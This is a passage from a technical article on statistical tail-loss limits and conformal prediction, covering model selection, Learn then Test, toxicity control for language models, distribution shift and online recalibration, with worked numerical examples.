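The AIC values also suggest that the averages are unstable. If they were computed on the 100 fitting months, as is usual, removing the penalty gives an average loss of about 9.6 nats for the Poisson model and 5.1 for the negative binomial. The Poisson model would then have done far worse on the months used to fit it than on the 20 new ones, presumably because a few extreme months landed in the fitting set. The curve isn't protected against this either, because its 20% point is the 17th smallest of only 20 losses.

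### Overshoot and undershoot

In the airfoil experiment, a spline model predicts the noise of a wing section in decibels from five features. Hult and colleagues drew 100 measurements for calibration and fitted the model to the other 1,403. The calibration draw favoured high frequencies and small displacements, so the limits apply to a next measurement drawn with the same preference.

The absolute error is the same whether a prediction is 5 decibels too high or 5 too low. Hult and colleagues therefore also computed the undershoot loss and the overshoot loss, which counts only how far the prediction lies above the truth. For α between about 2% and 8%, the overshoot limits were higher, so the worst errors were mostly predictions of too much noise. For an engineer who must stay below a maximum noise level, these errors are less dangerous than predictions of too little noise.

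Absolute errors don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. An engineer who wants a limit in each direction can compute both at α = 5%, taking the 96th smallest of the 100 losses for each. Both limits then hold for the next measurement with at least 90% confidence.

### Weight decay in a neural network

In the third experiment, Hult and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST and varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each network had three hidden layers of 250 units and was trained on 60,000 images. They used another 10,000 images for calibration and defined the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right digit. They assumed an infinite number of future predictions and set the confidence level to 99%.

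For β = 99%, a small amount of weight decay lowered the limit, and the best value was near 10⁻³. For β = 95%, weight decay only raised the limit. By the binomial formula, the limits are the 9,923rd and the 9,551st smallest losses, respectively. A likely reason for the difference is that weight decay makes a network less certain, which raises the loss a little on easy images and lowers it a lot on the few where the network was confidently wrong. The average loss combines the two effects, so a user can't tell from it which one a given setting produces.

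Hult and colleagues describe all their experiments as illustrative, and used small models and data sets to keep the running time short. The theorem covers any fitted model, so these choices don't weaken the guarantee. But this experiment and the housing experiment are the only ones with a batch size other than 1, and the simulation that checked the stated confidence used m = 1. None of the experiments tests whether people who see the curve choose better models than people who see the average.

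### Choosing the model with the lowest limit

The tuning experiment also raises a problem, because each limit is valid only for a network chosen in advance. Someone who computes the limit for every candidate, picks the lowest and reports it at 99% confidence has used the calibration images twice. A limit can be low because the network is good or because the calibration images happened to suit it, and picking the lowest favors networks of both kinds.

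Suppose ten house-price models are equally good and make unrelated errors, and each has 20 calibration errors. If each model's 19th smallest calibration error is used as its limit, a given model's error on the next house exceeds its limit with probability 9.5%. For the model with the lowest of the ten limits, that probability is about 21%. Real candidates tend to make similar mistakes, which makes the increase smaller.

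In *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024), a test on protein data used 400 candidate models, 500 calibration examples and a 90% coverage target. Picking the model with the narrowest prediction intervals reduced coverage to 88.1%. The general lower bound for this situation, taken from earlier work, is only 80.5%. In the paper's simulations with 100 calibration examples, coverage fell much further as the number of candidates grew.

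The simplest fix is to choose a model with one part of the held-out examples and compute the limit with the rest. In the protein experiment, splitting the 500 examples this way gave 90.2% coverage, with intervals about 6% wider.

The other repair keeps all the data together and applies the Bonferroni correction, computing each of the K candidates' limits at α/K. The chosen limit then holds with probability at least 1 − α, however the user chose it. For a single prediction, the largest calibration loss fails with probability 1/(n+1), so a finite limit requires

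1/(n+1) ≤ α/K, or n ≥ K/α − 1.

Ten candidates at α = 10% need 99 calibration losses, compared with nine for a single model.

How much this correction raises the limit depends on the batch size. With 200 calibration losses and one prediction to cover, going from one candidate to ten moves the limit from the 181st smallest loss to the 199th, close to the 99% quantile. Choosing a model on half the data and calibrating on the other half would give the 91st of 100 losses, so fresh data is usually better here. For an endless stream of predictions, α affects only the confidence, not the quantile. With ten networks in the MNIST experiment, each would need 99.9% confidence instead of 99%. Hult and colleagues could therefore have corrected for their tuning by moving the limit for β = 99% from the 9,923rd loss to the 9,930th, a very small change.

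Liang and colleagues propose a way to avoid both problems for conformal prediction sets. Like full conformal prediction, their method includes the new case in the calculation, so that the choice of model treats all n + 1 cases alike. On the protein data, its intervals covered 89.9% of cases and had an average width of 14.18, compared with 14.01 for the best single model.

### Learn then Test

Users often want to know which settings meet a requirement. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once.

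1. For each candidate setting, state the hypothesis that its risk is above the target.
2. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis from the calibration data.
3. Reject hypotheses by a rule that keeps the probability of even one false rejection at or below δ, such as rejecting those with a p-value of at most δ/K.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting on the resulting list meets the target. The user may use the same data to pick any of them, such as the cheapest. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing.

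Dividing δ by K makes each test needlessly strict when there are hundreds of similar settings. In fixed-sequence testing, the user orders the settings in advance from most to least promising, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. A false certification can happen only if the first bad setting in the list passes its test, which has probability at most δ. The order must not depend on the calibration data.

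Angelopoulos and colleagues mostly test average losses. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a version for quantiles, with the example of a wireless network that has to keep delays below 30 milliseconds for at least 90% of users. This version is closely tied to the limits of Hult and colleagues. If c of the n calibration losses are at or below the required value, a valid p-value is

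P[Binomial(n, β) ≥ c],

and the test at level α passes exactly when the limit for an endless stream is at or below that value. The data must be independent.

Suppose a bank requires 80% of errors to be within $85,000. The errors for 19 of the 20 houses are, so the p-value is 6.9% and the model passes at δ = 10%. If the bank were testing two models at δ/2 each, this one would fail, because it would need all 20 errors within $85,000. It would still pass as the first model in a fixed sequence.

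### Comparison with value-at-risk

Value-at-risk, a quantile of a financial loss, is a fixed number that isn't known exactly, whereas the level-α limit depends on which calibration losses the user drew. If the value-at-risk at level 1 − α were known, it would be a valid limit for one prediction. But a valid limit need not equal the value-at-risk, because it may be above the quantile or, with an unlucky calibration set, below it.

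Analysts usually estimate value-at-risk with a model of the losses. For the 20 houses, a normal curve with the sample's mean and standard deviation puts the 99% value-at-risk at about $108,000. One of the 20 errors was $140,000, and under that curve an error at least that large has a 1-in-2,000 chance. The rank method gives no finite limit at 99% confidence, because it needs at least 99 calibration errors. A heavier-tailed curve would fit better, but 20 errors are too few to determine which heavier-tailed curve is right.

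Hult and colleagues mention financial measures that do reflect the size of the worst losses, such as conditional value-at-risk, as a direction for further research.

### Language models

Several groups have since applied tail guarantees to language models. In 2023, *Prompt Risk Control* used them to pick the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The researchers tested 20 candidate prompts on 3,500 user requests with Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. The loss was a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and they required at least 92.5% of answers to score 0.05 or less, with 95% confidence. They then chose the prompt with the most helpful answers among those that passed.

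The prompt with the most helpful answers overall broke the toxicity limit on held-out requests, while the chosen prompt stayed within it. The two prompts read almost the same, and both asked for a helpful, pleasant chatbot that shares knowledge. But the answer at the 92.5% quantile of the rejected prompt's toxicity scores recommended putting a bomb in a roller coaster. The experiment made only one such selection, so it doesn't measure how often a chosen prompt would break the limit.

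For an endless stream of answers, a single prompt passes if about 3,264 of the 3,500 scores, or 93.3%, are at or below 0.05. Dividing the 5% failure probability among 20 prompts raises this to about 3,281. *Prompt Risk Control* used a somewhat stricter bound, also for an endless stream, that covers all quantiles at once. To cover only the next 1,000 answers, a single prompt would need about 3,290 scores at or below 0.05.

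Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, filter answers instead of choosing prompts. Their system draws several answers to a request and keeps those whose automatic score is below a threshold. The loss is the worst human toxicity rating among the answers kept, or zero if the system declines to answer. They set the threshold so that a quantile of this loss, or its conditional value-at-risk, stays at or below a target with 95% confidence.

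A test of this on Llama 2 7B used 10,000 requests, 6,000 of them for calibration. Averaged over 15 random splits, the measured risk stayed within the target, and for quantiles it was very close to the target. These averages don't show how often a single calibration fails. Even all 15 individual results would be too few to show this, since a 5% failure rate predicts fewer than one failure among them. To save money, the test also used scores from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, instead of human ratings. *Prompt Risk Control* used Detoxify too, so the results of both experiments are about the classifier's scores, not what people would find toxic.

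The 2025 method relies on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the calibration set grows. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues measured how often the method fails, using 200 calibration losses, batches of 500 predictions and 1,000 repetitions per task. The tasks were image analysis and labelling emotions in Reddit comments, not text generation. The loss was the share of correct labels or pixels that a model missed. The method had to keep the average loss over the worst fifth of cases to at most 0.4, with 90% confidence. The table gives the share of repetitions in which the batch exceeded this limit, which should be at most 10%.

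| Method | Tumours in medical images | Objects in photographs | Emotions in comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation (2025) | 15.6% | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Berk–Jones bound on all quantiles | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Occupancy method (2026) | 6.5% | 4.1% | 7.5% |

The Berk–Jones bound never failed, but with it the photograph model returned an average of 6.8 labels per image, compared with 3.3 for the occupancy method that Shi and colleagues propose. Like batch predictive inference, the occupancy method rounds each future loss up to the next calibration loss, but it then takes the 90% quantile of the risks over all arrangements. This ranks the arrangements by the calibration losses themselves, so the measured failure rates support the guarantee better than Lee and colleagues' counting argument, which can't establish it alone.

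With more calibration data and a different task, the normal approximation erred in the other direction. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) calibrated a fixed toxicity threshold for Llama 3.2-3B on 1,000 samples, with a target of 0.1 for the average of the worst 15% of losses. Even when the mix of requests didn't change, the threshold was so strict that toxicity stayed well below the target and the system rejected more answers than it had to.

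Tail guarantees can also help decide how a model runs. Language models keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and deleting part of it saves memory but can make answers worse. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) uses Learn then Test to certify that the probability of degradation beyond a fixed threshold is below a stated level.

Any method that filters a model's answers runs into a limit set by the model's own error rate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works it out for average losses between 0 and 1. Suppose a model's average loss is μ and the target α is lower. The best possible filter discards only answers with a loss of 1. If it discards a share A of all answers, the average loss of the rest is (μ − A)/(1 − A), which is at most α only if

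A ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The same formula applies to the share of answers whose loss is above the permitted level. If that share is 20% and the user allows 10% among the answers the filter returns, the filter has to withhold at least 11% of all answers.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target, using six open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and allowing a 10% failure probability. At targets below 20%, the most powerful of three certification methods certified 80 combinations, and the simplest certified 51. Rules of thumb for when a model should decline to answer exceeded the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. That is close to the 10% that the certified methods allow, but rules of thumb don't bound the failure probability in any particular deployment. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the average loss was 0.80, so a system would have to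 decline at least 78% of the questions to meet a 10% target.

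## What happens when future data differ from the calibration data?

If the data change between calibration and use, the guarantee no longer holds, and the stated confidence can be far too high. A change between training and calibration does not affect the guarantee, because only the calibration and future losses have to be exchangeable.

### A change before calibration

Hult and colleagues tested the harmless case on artificial data. They drew 100 training inputs x from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and set each outcome to x³ − x plus noise with standard deviation 1. They fitted a quadratic curve, then drew two calibration sets of 30, one from the training distribution and one whose inputs had mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.75.

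For a single future prediction, Hult and colleagues found 5%-tail losses nearly twice as large under the shifted inputs, because a quadratic approximates a cubic well only over a short range. The best quadratic is 0.25 away from the true curve at x = 0, two standard deviations below the training mean, but 4 away at x = −0.75, two standard deviations below the shifted mean. The exact ratio of the losses means little. With n = 30 and α = 5%, each limit is the largest of the 30 losses, so the ratio compares two individual errors. Each limit is valid for future data like its own calibration data.

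A second test used 333 records of penguins from three species. The researchers trained a model on 150 of the records to predict species, and the loss was one minus the probability the model gave to the correct species. From the other 183 records, they drew one calibration set of 50 at random and another in which a record's chance of selection was proportional to its loss. The second set gave a higher limit at every α.

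The biased penguin sample isn't strictly exchangeable with the next bird drawn the same way. High-loss birds tend to be drawn early, so the next bird tends to have a lower loss than those already drawn, which makes the bound conservative here.

Other methods detect shifts by comparing only the inputs, so they don't need true answers. Hult and colleagues object that these methods don't measure the model's loss, which is what matters. Their own limit applies to the loss, but it requires labelled examples from the new setting.

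### A change after calibration

Coverage can fall below its target when future data differ from the calibration data, as in election forecasting. Counties in the eastern United States tend to report their votes first, so a forecaster has to learn from them and predict the rest. Barber and colleagues simulated this with 2020 presidential election data, using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 others. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered the true change in only 74.3% of those other counties.

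The total variation distance between two distributions measures how much a change from one to the other can weaken the guarantee. It is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. If rural houses rise from 20% to 21% of sales and nothing else changes, the distance between the old and new distributions of sales is 1%.

If the joint distribution of the n + m losses is within total variation distance δ of an exchangeable one, the guarantee fails with probability at most α + δ, where α is the stated failure probability. This holds because failure is an event, and the two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most δ. When α is small, δ can make up most of the bound. With α = 0.1% and δ = 1%, failure could be 11 times as likely as stated.

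The distance δ can grow with the batch size. If m independent future losses each come from a distribution at distance ε from the calibration distribution, δ can be as large as 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is close to mε when mε is small. With the 150 California calibration losses, a batch of 30 and β = 80%, the limit has rank 132 and fails with probability 9.3% without drift. A drift of ε = 1% gives a δ of up to 26%, which raises the bound on the failure probability to 35%. With the same drift and a batch of 100, δ could reach 63%.

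These figures overstate the danger for independent losses. A 1% drift lowers the share of future losses at or below any given limit by at most one percentage point. With this reduced share, the binomial calculation gives a failure probability of about 12% at worst, up from 9.3%. Using rank 134 instead of rank 132 brings it back below 10%.

Large batches are even more vulnerable to drift when the calibration set is also large. With 10,000 calibration losses and an endless stream, the limit for β = 80% at 90% confidence covers, on average, only about half a percentage point more than 80%. A one-point drift exceeds that margin and can raise the failure probability from 10% to about 89%. The shortfall stays small, since at least 79% of losses remain under the limit with 90% confidence. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the same kind of result,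 in which a shift of distance ρ lowers coverage by at most ρ, both for one new case and for the long-run share. A user who expects a drift of at most one point can allow for it by computing the limit for 81% instead of 80%.

Coverage can be good even when δ is large. In an example by Barber and colleagues, outcomes are 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 alternates between 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε. Over a long record the alternation is easy to detect, so δ is almost 1 and the bound α + δ is useless. But the distributions of any two outcomes differ by at most 2ε, and conformal prediction loses at most 4ε of coverage for the next outcome. Their proof compares the data with a version in which the new case swaps places with one calibration case, then averages over the calibration cases. The comparison depends only on the losses, so a change in a feature that the model ignores may not reduce coverage.

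### Reweighting the calibration losses

If the mix of cases changes in a known way, the calibration losses can be weighted to match the new mix. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome for any given input does not. Each calibration loss is weighted by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common its input is in the future data as in the calibration data. The new case is weighted by the same rule, and its loss is treated as infinite. The limit is the smallest loss with at least a fraction 1 − α of the total weight at or below it.

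Suppose rural houses make up 20% of sales now and will make up 50% next year. Four of the 20 calibration houses are rural, with errors of $41,000, $60,000, $85,000 and $140,000. Each rural house gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each of the others 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the 20 weights add up to 20. At 80% confidence, the unweighted limit on the error for one sale is $48,000. With the weights, it is $85,000 if the next house is in the city and $140,000 if it is rural.

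Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. They split the data at random 5,000 times and built a shifted test set by sampling some inputs more often than others, with known weights. The target coverage was 90%.

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | none | 90.2% |
| Shifted | none | 82.2% |
| Shifted | true ratio | 90.8% |
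| Shifted | ratio estimated from inputs | 91.0% |

Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from future ones and using its odds as weights. This requires future inputs but not their outcomes. Average coverage was 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests. The artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes, so real shifts may be harder to correct for. The random forests sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of coming from the future data, which would have produced an infinite weight, so the researchers capped the probabilities at 99%.

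Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is commonly estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 20 houses this is 400/31.25, or about 13. In the airfoil test, coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

The original result covers one new case, and Lee and colleagues extend it to a batch. They use rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the kept cases resemble the future ones. The ordinary batch method then applies to the kept cases. In the house example, the method keeps every rural house and each city house with probability 0.25, or eight houses on average. With eight houses, at least one of the next two errors will, with 90% confidence, be no larger than the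 7th smallest kept error, which is $85,000, compared with $35,000 before the shift. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies the long-run share of cases that one calibration set covers, for weighted methods that also need a known ratio.

Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same weighting to label shift, in which the frequency of each outcome changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same, as when an outbreak makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms. Neither version of the weighting helps when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, as it can after a jump in interest rates.

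### Favouring recent data

Barber and colleagues' method needs no likelihood ratio. The user fixes the weights in advance, giving more weight to the calibration cases likely to resemble the next one. For data that arrive over time, the weights can shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step into the past. If the losses are exchangeable, the guarantee holds in full. Otherwise, coverage falls by at most a weighted average of the distances from the swapping argument, so unrepresentative old cases reduce it only slightly if their weights are small.

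For example, if ρ = 0.99 and the data are independent, with a distribution that moves by at most 0.01% at each step, coverage falls by at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or two percentage points. If the distribution instead changed abruptly k steps ago, coverage falls by at most ρᵏ, which is 37 percentage points for k = 100 and 5 for k = 300.

The weights limit how much past data can contribute. With ρ = 0.99, the calibration weights add up to less than 99 however long the record is, and the imaginary infinite loss has a weight of 1. The infinite loss therefore always holds more than 1% of the total weight, so no finite bound exists at 99% confidence. A user who worries about rare failures needs to reduce the weight of past data more slowly.

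In a simulation with two abrupt changes in 2,000 steps, giving recent calibration data more weight raised average coverage from 83.5% to 88.4%, against a target of 90%. On the Australian electricity data, it raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. Fitting the model with more weight on recent data as well gave 89.3% coverage and intervals 7% narrower than the original ones, because the model had improved.

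Barber and colleagues state their theorem for one future point. Markov's inequality turns any one-point guarantee into a loose one for a batch. If each of 30 predictions has a loss above its limit with probability at most 2.33%, the expected number above the limit is at most 0.7, so the probability of seven or more is at most 0.7/7 = 10%. With 150 exchangeable calibration losses, this method must set the limit at the 148th smallest loss, whereas the batch bound uses the 132nd.

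### Adjusting the limit as losses arrive

If the true answer arrives soon after each prediction, the user can adjust the limit each time. When a loss exceeds the limit, the limit rises by η(1 − α), where η is a step size. Otherwise it falls by ηα. With α = 10% and η = $10,000, it rises by $9,000 or falls by $1,000, so it stays level on average when one loss in ten exceeds it.

For losses between 0 and B and a starting limit in the same range, the number of misses after T predictions is always within (B + η)/η of αT. With a cap B of $500,000, this margin is 51, so there will be between 949 and 1,051 misses after 10,000 predictions, however the data change. This guarantee is certain, but the limit moves during the batch, so nobody can quote it in advance.

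Long-run coverage is a weak requirement by itself. A user could reach 90% coverage by setting an infinite limit nine times out of ten and an impossibly low one the tenth time. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, therefore measure how far the coverage at each step, given the past data, is from its target, and add up the gaps. If the total is much less than the number of steps, most predictions have nearly the right coverage.

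One algorithm calibrates on recent data and restarts when the number of misses strays too far from what the target implies. Suppose it makes T predictions on independent data. If the loss distribution changes abruptly N times, the gaps between the actual and target miss rates add up to the order of √((N+1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the distribution drifts gradually, they add up to the order of √T + V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where V is the total drift. The algorithm doesn't need N or V as inputs, and provably no method based on past losses can achieve better rates.

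The constants in these rates are large. Suppose the algorithm begins a calibration round at about the 10,000th prediction, with α = 10%, and every later loss exceeds the limit. With the theorem's detection threshold, the algorithm would reset only after about 7,500 consecutive misses. A practical version would need a more sensitive threshold, which the theorem doesn't cover.

In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) ask whether one method can guarantee long-run coverage on any data and still perform as well as ordinary conformal prediction when the data are independent and do not drift. They require the number of misses in the first T predictions to stay within κ·T^(1−r) of αT for every T, where κ is a constant and a larger r is stricter. This requirement doesn't worsen the rate at which coverage gaps accumulate unless r is above 1/2, in which case it must.

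The change comes at r = 1/2 because of chance variation. Even with a perfect limit, the number of misses in 10,000 independent predictions has a standard deviation of 30 when α = 10%. With κ = 0.5 and r = 1/2, the count may stray by 50, which leaves room for most of this variation. With r = 1 it may stray by only half a miss, so the method has to fix the outcome of almost every prediction in advance, using an infinite limit to guarantee a success or an impossibly low one to guarantee a miss.

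The method that achieves the best rate uses the ordinary conformal limit and overrides it only when the next loss could break the requirement. The moving limit described above accumulates gaps faster, even when its steps shrink over time, because it keeps adjusting after chance misses. In simulations of 250,000 steps, the override method did better at all three values of r that Gui and colleagues compared.

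### Large losses in one group

Even without drift, and even if the calibration set isn't reused or used to select a model, the guarantee can be misleading because the losses above the limit can concentrate in one group, as the misses did in Vovk's spam filter. If rural houses are 20% of sales, a limit for 80% of losses can hold while the loss on every rural house exceeds it.

Vovk's remedy, a separate limit for each group, works only when the groups are known, but a single strict limit protects even groups that nobody has identified. If at most 2% of all losses exceed the limit, then in any group that makes up at least 10% of cases, at most 20% can exceed it, because 20% of 10% is 2%. Setting such a limit for an endless stream of predictions at 95% confidence takes at least 149 calibration losses. A limit that covers 80% of one known group takes only 14, but they must all come from that group.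 The single limit is also higher for everybody, because it has to reach the 98% quantile of all losses.

The protection is weaker for smaller groups. If 2% of losses are above the limit, those can include every loss in a group that makes up 2% of cases.

### When the model's use changes the cases

Calibration cases also stop being representative when people respond to the model. Suppose the housing market stays the same, and a company considers ten houses whose asking prices all equal their true values. It buys the one whose model estimate is furthest above its asking price, which is the house the model overestimates most. If the 20 calibration errors are overestimates, the limit of $85,000 fails for a randomly chosen house with probability 9.5%. For the house the company buys, it fails if any of the ten errors is above the limit, which has probability 56.3%.

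The company can protect itself by treating all ten houses as the batch and setting β = 100%, since a limit that holds for every house also holds for the one the company picks. This requires 90 calibration losses for 90% confidence.

The problem is harder when the calibration data influence which cases come next, as when an engineer uses them to choose which designs to test. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this feedback covariate shift. The future distribution depends on the particular calibration data drawn, whereas in ordinary covariate shift it is fixed in advance. Weighted conformal prediction extends to one round of such feedback, with weights that reflect how the new inputs depended on the earlier data.

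*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies groups of interacting robots whose controllers use safety margins. Updating the margins changes how the robots move, which can change the distribution of the scores used for calibration and invalidate the guarantee. The method compares each score under the new margins with the score that the same random events would have produced under the old ones, and allows for the difference. This requires knowing how the system responds to a change in the margins. A company whose customers change their behaviour after seeing its predictions rarely knows how they will respond, so the safest course is to collect new calibration losses after the change.
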